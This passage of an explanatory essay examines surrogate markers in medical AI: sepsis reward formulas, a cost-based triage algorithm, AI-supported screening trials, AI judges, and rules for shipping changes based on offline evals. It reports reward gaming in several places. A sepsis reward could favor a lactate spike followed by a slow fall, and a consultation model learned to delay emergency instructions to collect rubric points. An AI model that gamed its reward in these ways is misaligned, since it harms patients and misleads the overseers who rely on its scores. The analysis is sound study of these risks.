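Researchers have also trained systems to recommend fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. The hand-written reward functions of these systems often include two markers, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score and blood lactate. SOFA gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, and a higher total means worse organ failure. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues receive too little oxygen.

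As in drug trials, these markers are attractive because they provide feedback before the patient's outcome is known. A system may choose a dose every four hours for three days, and the markers provide feedback after each one, whereas survival provides it only once.

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, publish their full formula. They trained a language model, SepsisAgent, with data from 20,092 intensive care stays. Before choosing a dose, it can try several in a simulator that predicts how the patient would respond. For each four-hour step, the marker reward is

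reward = −0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

The tanh function flattens large changes, so lactate can never add or subtract more than 2 points in one step. The researchers also subtract 0.025 points whenever SOFA stays at the same level above zero. At the end, the system gains 15 points if the patient survives and loses 15 if the patient dies.

Suppose a patient's lactate falls from 8 to 2 millimoles per liter in six equal steps, and her SOFA score falls at every step, from 10 to 2.

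| | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in lactate | 6 × 2 × tanh(1), where tanh(1) = 0.76 | 9.1 |
| Fall in SOFA | 8 × 0.125 | 1.0 |
| Both markers | | 10.1 |
| Survival instead of death | 15 − (−15) | 30 |

If this patient dies despite her better markers, her total reward is −4.9. A patient who survives even though her markers worsen by the same amounts and at the same pace gets about +4.9, so the survivor correctly gets the higher reward.

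However, the system has to choose a dose before the patient's outcome is known, so it weighs marker points against the probability of death. The rewards for survival and death differ by 30 points, so each percentage point of mortality risk is worth 0.3 points. Lowering lactate by 1 unit in one step, when it would otherwise have stayed level, earns 1.5 points, as much as cutting the risk of death by 5 percentage points. Other things being equal, a system that maximized this reward would accept a dose that lowered lactate by that much and raised the risk of death by 4 percentage points.

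The formula can also reward a sharp rise in lactate followed by a slow fall. If lactate jumps by 6 units in one step, the system loses 2 points, but it gains 9.1 if lactate then comes back down by 1 unit per step. The system would gain about 7 points overall, though the patient was no better off than before. A 72-hour record has only 18 steps, too few for such cycles to add up to 30 points, and Wu and colleagues do not report that their system exploited this flaw.

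The formula also includes safeguards: the researchers subtract 10 points for breaking treatment guidelines, and they scale down and cap the total so that a survivor's marker points stop counting once they reach 5.

Some designers leave survival out of the reward. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) uses 770 intensive care records to build simulated patients on which others can compare treatment systems. Its sepsis reward is the negative of a modified SOFA score, minus a penalty for using vasopressors. The circulation part of the score depends only on the vasopressor dose. Doctors read a high dose as a sign that the circulation is failing, but a system that controls the dose can improve this part of the score by giving less of the drug, even if blood pressure falls.

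Wang and colleagues track lactate separately as a safety check against such problems. In one comparison, letting the system choose when to adjust treatment improved the average organ score slightly, from 7.23 to 7.16, but the share of time patients spent with lactate below the danger level fell from 91 to 88 percent. Both differences are small compared with the variation between patients.

An average can also hide dangerous readings. In 10 simulated patients with acute low blood pressure, one system achieved an average pressure of 78 mm Hg, within the target range of 65 to 80. But pressure was at or above 65 only 53 percent of the time. The average was in range because readings that were far too high offset the low ones.

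### What old records can show about a sepsis system

Wu and colleagues compared SepsisAgent with doctors by using the records of 725 patients whom it never treated. This method gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to choose what the system would have chosen, and the number of such patients falls quickly with each step. If doctors agreed with a system 80 percent of the time at each of 18 steps, only about 13 of 725 patients would have received the treatment it recommended throughout.

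The answer can therefore depend on how researchers do the weighting. Wu and colleagues used three standard methods and included the AI Clinician, a well-known sepsis system from 2018. Higher values are better:

| | Doubly robust | Weighted by whole stay | Weighted by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 5.06 | 5.27 | 10.82 |
| AI Clinician | 5.98 | 9.94 | 9.88 |
| SepsisAgent | 10.01 | 11.14 | 23.40 |

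The AI Clinician did better than doctors by two of the three methods and worse by the third. SepsisAgent did better than doctors by all three. These values are estimates of total reward, not of lives saved. Wang and colleagues point out that testing on another hospital's records would not solve the underlying problem, because no record contains the result of a treatment the patient did not receive.

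Wu and colleagues gave several general-purpose language models access to the simulator without training them to use it. The models tended to favor an immediate recovery in one marker, blood pressure, and overlooked the later risks of too much fluid or vasopressor. Four reviewers trained in emergency medicine checked the failures in 241 cases. The models overdosed patients in 7 to 10 percent of these cases, compared with 0.8 percent for SepsisAgent. No real patient received these doses, so the finding is a warning about how such models behave, not evidence of deaths.

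Researchers could test a system's advice in intensive care by randomizing whether doctors see it, leaving the final decision to the doctors and counting deaths. Wu and colleagues consider direct experiments on intensive care patients infeasible, and few hospitals would let an untested system choose doses by itself. But researchers have already randomized patients with septic shock to receive more or less fluid.

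### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

The best-documented failure of a proxy in deployed medical software involved the cost of care rather than a health marker. Many US health systems use algorithms to choose which patients to offer extra help, such as more attention from nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

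Cost depends on both how sick patients are and how much care they receive. It seemed a reasonable stand-in for illness because sicker patients usually cost more, and the algorithm predicted it well. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so the algorithm gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the program, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, and white patients had 3.8. The researchers estimated that removing this gap would have raised the Black share of qualifying patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

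They then trained new versions on the same kind of data but changed the label, the quantity the algorithm learns to predict. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted cost and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the manufacturer on a version that combined predictions of health and cost. It reduced the bias by 84 percent, measured by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than White patients with the same score.

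The number of chronic conditions is still a proxy. A patient who seldom sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, and the sickest patients are not necessarily the ones extra nursing helps most. The study is strong evidence that a deployed algorithm directed help away from people who needed it, but it did not measure how many became sicker or died because they missed out on the program, so it gives no death toll like CAST's.

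### Trials of medical AI that measure a surrogate

Even a randomized trial of an AI system may measure only surrogate endpoints. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists without it. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, report that radiologists found 80.5 percent of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8 percent without it. The remaining cancers, found between screenings, were 12 percent less common with AI, but chance could explain that difference.

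Breast cancer screening aims to prevent deaths, and finding more cancers does that only if earlier treatment changes the women's outcomes. Some tumors grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, and women with these tumors gain nothing from surgery. The number of cancers that appear between screenings is a better guide than the number found at screening, because the previous screening either missed these cancers or took place before they were visible.

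Assuming groups of equal size, the published percentages imply that for every 100 cancers radiologists found at screening without AI, about 36 more appeared before the next screening. With AI, radiologists found about 129 cancers at screening, and about four fewer appeared before the next one. Most of the 29 extra cancers would therefore not have surfaced in that time. They may include both dangerous tumors that doctors can now treat earlier and harmless ones, and only longer follow-up can show how many there are of each. The trial is good evidence that AI helps radiologists find cancer, but it does not yet show that fewer women die.

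AI programs for people with or at risk of diabetes often have HbA1c or weight as their main outcome. In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, Mathioudakis and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 368 adults with prediabetes to an AI-driven app or to human coaches. Participants succeeded if, after a year, they had lost 5 percent of their weight, lost 4 percent and exercised for 150 minutes a week, or lowered their HbA1c by 0.2 points. With the app, 31.7 percent succeeded, compared with 31.9 percent with the coaches.

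This surrogate has better support than most. An earlier trial showed that a human-led program of diet and exercise prevents many cases of diabetes, and an app that gets people to eat less and walk more should work in much the same way. The HbA1c criterion is the weak point, because a reading can drift by 0.2 points without any real change in health. People would meet the criterion by chance equally often in both groups, which would make the two programs look more alike than they are. The trial was not designed to measure heart attacks or deaths.

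### When one AI grades another

For AI systems that write text, the surrogate may be a score from another AI. Clinicians cannot read every note or answer these systems produce, so developers use a second model, called an AI judge, to grade the text against a list of criteria. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) warn in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that once developers use these scores to choose or train a system, they also select for errors that the judge fails to detect.

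For example, a system that drafts medical notes might leave out the doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. In one study, AI judges of eight different designs did little better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a fact removed. If developers keep whichever version of the system such judges score highest, omissions could persist or become more common while the scores improve.

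Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a model trained for medical consultations on a reward that added up points for separate items. The model learned to delay the most important instruction, such as calling emergency services, and made up the lost points by adding other advice. Its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged by doctors' criteria that were not used in training.

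In another study, researchers wrote a prompt to make medical models less overconfident. Unsafe overconfidence fell by 24.7 percentage points when one AI model scored the answers, but by 13.1 points when a model from another family scored them. The prompt also reduced the share of correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model tested. A developer who checked only the first score would have seen a large gain in safety and missed the drop in correct diagnoses.

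## Which safeguards from drug trials carry over to AI?

An AI judge's score can mislead a developer, much as heart recordings misled doctors before CAST. Medicine has four main safeguards against such mistakes: randomized trials that count final outcomes, independent boards that can stop a trial, validation of a marker across many trials, and follow-up after approval. AI developers could use all four, but each needs data or independence that they often lack.

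### Randomized trials that count final outcomes

A randomized trial needs treatment assigned by chance, enough patients, and a record of what happened to them. Trials of medical AI can often meet these requirements. A health system can turn on a program in randomly chosen clinics, and its records already show who went to the hospital and who died. Randomizing clinics takes more patients than randomizing individuals. But when individuals are randomized, a doctor may apply what they learned from the program's advice about one patient to another who was meant to be treated without it.

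Few studies of medical AI have tested whether it improves patients' health. None of the 20 studies in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* measured health outcomes, although one enrolled 30,405 people and another 25,598. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* found only one study in which a better diagnostic process led to a clinical improvement, which was fewer unnecessary biopsies or excisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* concludes that these systems clearly change what clinicians do, but that there is much less evidence that they change what happens to patients.

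Some trials randomize patients but measure a marker instead of a clinical outcome. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* lists a trial of 168 adults with diabetes and depression. Daily steps rose by 19 percent among those who received messages chosen by an adaptive AI, compared with 1.6 percent among those who received random messages. More walking is probably good for them, but a step count cannot show whether they were less depressed or had fewer complications. Clinical endpoints take longer to measure, and faster software does not change that. *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, notes that data on cancers found between screenings may take years to collect.

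### Boards that can stop a trial

The CAST board could stop two heart drugs because it was independent, saw how many patients died in each treatment group, and had a placebo group for comparison. A board's decision about AI could take effect quickly, because a company can usually restore an earlier version of its software faster than doctors can change thousands of prescriptions. But if the company updates every hospital at once, the board has no comparison group, and a small rise in deaths will be hard to distinguish from chance.

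Abou Mrad and colleagues propose some of what a board would need. People who did not help build the AI judge or choose the new version should compare answers from the old and new versions without knowing which version produced each. The developer should also commit in advance to withdraw the new version if clinical performance falls short, even if the judge's scores improve. To detect slow deterioration, they suggest a chart that adds up small departures from expected performance until the total crosses a limit. Hospitals have used such charts for surgery. Switching off a system has its own risk, though, if the system was blocking unsafe advice.

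### Treating each product change as a trial

Validating a marker across many trials is the safeguard that carries over most directly. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies it to products built on language models. Before releasing a change to such a product, a company usually runs an offline evaluation, in which a grader, often an AI judge, scores the old and new versions' answers on a set of tasks. The company can also run an A/B test, a randomized trial in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. The evaluation is quicker, so companies would like to know when they can skip the A/B test.

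For AI, the test score corresponds to the marker, the user's outcome to the endpoint, and each product change to one trial. In Schultzberg's main example, a customer-support system, a judge scores whether each reply correctly resolves the customer's problem. The outcome is whether the problem actually goes away, with no handover to a human and no further contact within seven days.

Companies usually check whether an automated judge agrees with human graders, but they also need to know whether changes that raised the judge's score more also helped users more. Agreement with graders doesn't establish this, just as a health marker can predict which patients will die without predicting which drugs will save them. To check, a company needs a log of past changes for which it measured the effects on both the score and users.

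### The ship, test or kill rule

The company uses that log to estimate the probability that a new change will help users, given its effect on the score. If the company accepts a 10 percent risk of error, it ships the change when the probability of a benefit is at least 90 percent, drops it when that probability is at most 10 percent, and runs an A/B test otherwise.

In Schultzberg's numerical example, the average change raises the score by 0.5 percentage points and the share of resolved problems by 0.05 points. The R-squared between the true effects is 0.6. For a change that raises the score by x points, the expected effect on resolved problems is then

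expected effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

with a standard deviation of about 0.216 points around it. If x is 2.94, the expected effect is 0.277, or 1.28 standard deviations above zero. A normal curve has 10 percent of its area below that distance from its center, so 2.94 is the threshold for shipping. The same calculation gives a lower threshold of −3.02.

| Change in test score | Decision | Share of changes |
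|---|---|---|
| 2.94 points or more | Ship | 14% |
| Between −3.02 and 2.94 | Run an A/B test | 80% |
| −3.02 points or less | Kill | 6% |

Even with this fairly strong relation, four in five changes need an A/B test. If the R-squared were 0.3, the threshold for shipping would rise to 4.84 points, and the company could ship fewer than 3 percent of changes on the score alone.

The rule limits how often the company ships a change that fails to help, but not how much damage such a change does. A support team may not need that distinction, but a hospital would, because a 10 percent chance of extra deaths is much worse than a 10 percent chance of slightly slower service.

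### How the log can mislead

Random error can make a good test look useless. The log contains only estimates of each change's effects. In the example, the true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and measurement error adds 1, so 80 percent of the observed variation is real. For resolved problems, the true variance and the error variance are both 0.09, so half is real. The R-squared in the log is therefore

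0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

although the true value is 0.6. A company can correct for this by subtracting the error variances, which it can estimate from the size of each experiment.

The correction fails if the two errors are correlated. If the company scores the same conversations in which it measures user outcomes, an unusually easy batch of customers raises both the scores and the measured outcomes. In a simulation where the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the corrected R-squared was 0.98 instead of 0.6, and the company shipped more useless or harmful changes than the 10 percent limit allows.

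Bias in the judge is harder to correct. Suppose a new version answers 2 percentage points more tasks correctly, but the judge is 3 points less likely to mark a correct answer as correct when it is written in the new version's style. The score then falls by about 0.25 points. Adding more tasks only makes the wrong result more precise, so the company needs people to grade answers from both versions.

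Combining data on different kinds of change can also mislead. Schultzberg simulated one kind for which the score predicted outcomes well (an R-squared of 0.72) and another for which it barely did (0.02); the combined R-squared was 0.27. When the company used the combined log to judge the second kind, 10.6 percent of the changes it shipped failed to help, despite a 5 percent limit on errors. Similarly, tumor growth predicted survival less well under modern colorectal cancer drugs than under older ones.

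Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 real headline changes from the archive of Upworthy, a news site that had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was whether they clicked. The corrected R-squared was only 0.023. Under the rule, the company could have adopted a new headline without an A/B test only if its rating rose by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so all 183 changes needed a test.

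This result is a good sign for the rule, because applying it did not lead to approving changes based on a useless score. The result is weak evidence against AI judges in general, because a clear headline may attract fewer clicks than a teasing one. The rule is still unproven on a working AI product, since Schultzberg's other tests were simulations.

### Random audits after release

Once a company uses the rule, it stops measuring outcomes for the changes it ships without an A/B test. In the support example, it would run A/B tests only when the change in score was between −3.02 and 2.94 points. If large gains in the score stopped helping customers, the company would have almost no data to show it.

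Schultzberg simulated such a failure. After a certain date, increasing a change's true effect on the score beyond 2 points reduced its benefit. The company continued to ship about 19 of every 150 changes without a test, and 31 percent of those failed to help, about three times the promised limit. Monitoring the ordinary A/B tests revealed the problem in only 1.7 percent of simulated runs. When the company also ran A/B tests on a random 40 percent of the changes it would otherwise have shipped untested, it detected the problem in 96 percent of runs. These audits ran alongside the release, so they did not delay it, but some users had to keep the old version for comparison.

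An audit needs enough outcomes to be informative. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) examines an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, in which early signals such as website visits stood in for purchases. The estimated effect on purchases was wrong by 24.9 percent on average, but a check against the purchases already on record flagged a problem in only 11 percent of random splits of the data. In an advertising experiment with 14 million users, the same kind of check detected the problem. A hospital that audits a few hundred patients could therefore approve a misleading score.

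Each new version of an AI system also needs its own check. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) adjusted a cheap AI judge's scores to match a small set of trusted ratings, then tested whether the adjustment still worked for other versions of a chatbot. The adjustment failed for a version designed to be unhelpful, and a small sample of trusted ratings exposed the failure. But those ratings came from a stronger AI model, so the experiment does not show that the adjusted scores track what users need.

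### What technology companies have found

Online companies have far more trials to learn from than medicine does. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. Most of these experiments last days or weeks, although the companies care about results over months or years.

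Short experiments often lead to the same decision as long ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, compared predictions from 14 days of data with results after 63 days in 200 Netflix experiments, which tested 1,098 new versions. The predictions matched the results about 95 percent of the time on whether a version had a significant effect and in which direction. Of the versions that looked worth launching after 14 days, 79 percent still did after 63, and none proved significantly harmful.

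That result is less impressive than it looks. About 79 percent of the 63-day results were not significant, so a rule that never found any effect would have agreed just as often. The marker and the outcome were also the same measurement, and the 63-day average included the first 14 days. Predicting deaths from a blood test is much harder. Netflix has nonetheless found past experiments useful for choosing metrics. It used 123 of them to justify a new short-term metric, which it had since computed for 257 tests, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025).

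The workshop participants mostly agreed that an effect seldom changes direction between the short and long run, but they described several exceptions. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. When Facebook removed some of its defenses against clickbait for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month and less active after two years.

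Nobody has systematically catalogued cases where a short-term metric improved but the long-term outcome got worse. Companies also usually stop an experiment early if it looks very bad, so the long-run evidence includes few treatments that did serious harm, which are the ones a safety reviewer most needs to predict. Averages can also hide harm to smaller groups. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) simulated 30 experiments from video-viewing records. The best short-term metrics correctly predicted the direction of the long-term effect in 97 percent of experiments overall, but when users were split into groups, the metrics pointed against the overall long-term effect in 68 percent of comparisons. With only 7,176 users, chance could explain many of those reversals.

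Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. But even their long-term outcomes are mostly business measures, such as the number of daily users. A person may use an app every day and wish she didn't, so accurately predicting daily use does not show that the product is good for her.

### Design measures and their gaps

Developers can also build systems that depend less on a single marker, for example by combining several. In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023), Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues combined three short-term metrics using 307 experiments on a recommendation system. The combined metric matched long-term decisions slightly better than the best single metric (0.67 compared with 0.61, where 1 is best). It also produced a clear result in 18 percent of experiments, compared with 6 percent for the best single metric.

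Measuring several markers offers little protection if they all miss the same harm. Torcetrapib improved both HDL and LDL cholesterol, but more patients died taking it than in the comparison group. AI judges can also share errors. In a pediatric evaluation that Abou Mrad and colleagues describe, panels of different models agreed with physicians no better than the best single judge did, and the judges agreed with one another more than with the physicians.

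Another safeguard is to keep the system close to known practice. This worked well in Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin simulation but less well in their pandemic simulation, where ordinary policy scored −12.3 on the true goal and a system that pursued the proxy without restraint scored −29.6. The best restrained system scored −10.2, while one trained directly on the true goal scored −2.7. Restraint prevented the harm but achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement over ordinary policy. Staying close to ordinary practice also preserves its mistakes, such as the suppression of extra heartbeats before CAST.

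A system could instead remain uncertain about its goal. It would treat its reward function as evidence of what people want, consider other goals that fit the same evidence, and ask before acting when those goals would lead to different treatments. For example, if it were unsure whether a frail woman cared more about lowering her HbA1c or avoiding falls, it would ask before recommending more insulin. This helps only if her real goal is among those it considers.

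Asking patients directly is simpler, but few studies do it. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* found that none of the trials it reviewed used patient-reported outcomes. Patients' answers can reveal that a system is pursuing the wrong goal, but they cannot show whether a treatment will achieve what patients want. The doctors who prescribed encainide knew that their patients wanted to live, but they were wrong about what the drug would do, and talking more with patients would not have corrected that mistake.

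### Where drugs and AI systems differ

A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but an AI system may behave differently after its developer updates the model, its instructions or its tools. A trial of one version is therefore weaker evidence about the next. The FDA lets manufacturers describe planned changes, and how they will test them, in a predetermined change control plan. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that the guidance on these plans calls for separate test data but sets no standard for how accurate an AI judge must be.

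Unlike a drug, an AI system trained on a marker looks for new ways to move it, and it can find methods that were absent from the trials that validated the marker. One participant in the industry workshop gave an example in which people do this. Suppose activity on day 7 has always predicted activity on day 60. A team that sends everyone a notification every seven days can raise day-7 activity without affecting day-60 activity. An AI system could discover the same trick without anyone intending it, so a marker may need revalidation whenever the system learns a new strategy.

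Other differences favor AI. Developers can run many more experiments on software than drug companies can run on patients, and they can test dangerous situations in simulation first. A medical program connected to health records could keep counting admissions and deaths for as long as doctors use it. But deaths still accumulate slowly. Schultzberg's example assumes a log of 200 past changes. If each change needed a mortality trial with 6,400 patients, the number calculated at the start, the log would require 1.28 million patients. Smaller trials could contribute, but they would add the kind of noise that makes a true R-squared of 0.6 look like 0.24.

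### Would waiting for outcomes cost lives?

The case for speed is that patients may die while researchers wait for proof that a life-saving treatment works. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument for shorter product tests. Two-week tests would miss about a third of the worthwhile changes, but a company could make up for this by running 53 percent more tests. Replacing two-month tests with two-week tests could allow it to run up to four times as many.

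An invented example shows when a trial is worth the delay. Suppose a program has an 80 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives a year and a 20 percent chance of causing 1,000 extra deaths a year. Releasing it everywhere immediately would save an average of 600 lives a year. If doctors waited for a two-year trial and then used the program only if it worked, it would save no lives during the trial and an average of 800 a year afterward. Waiting would save more lives if the program stayed in use for more than eight years, including the trial.

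Few AI systems stay unchanged for eight years, which strengthens the case for speed. But the calculation depends on the 80 percent estimate, and many cardiologists before CAST would have given their drugs much better odds. A bad launch at Netflix is also easy to reverse, unlike a patient's death. A trial's result can remain useful after the tested version is retired, if later versions are optimized for the same marker.

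A health system can also reduce the delay by introducing the program immediately in a random half of its clinics. In the example, that would save 300 lives a year on average during the trial, and the benefit of testing would exceed the harm from delay after five years instead of eight. If a program can't reach every clinic at once, introducing it in random order would provide a comparison group without increasing patients' average wait.
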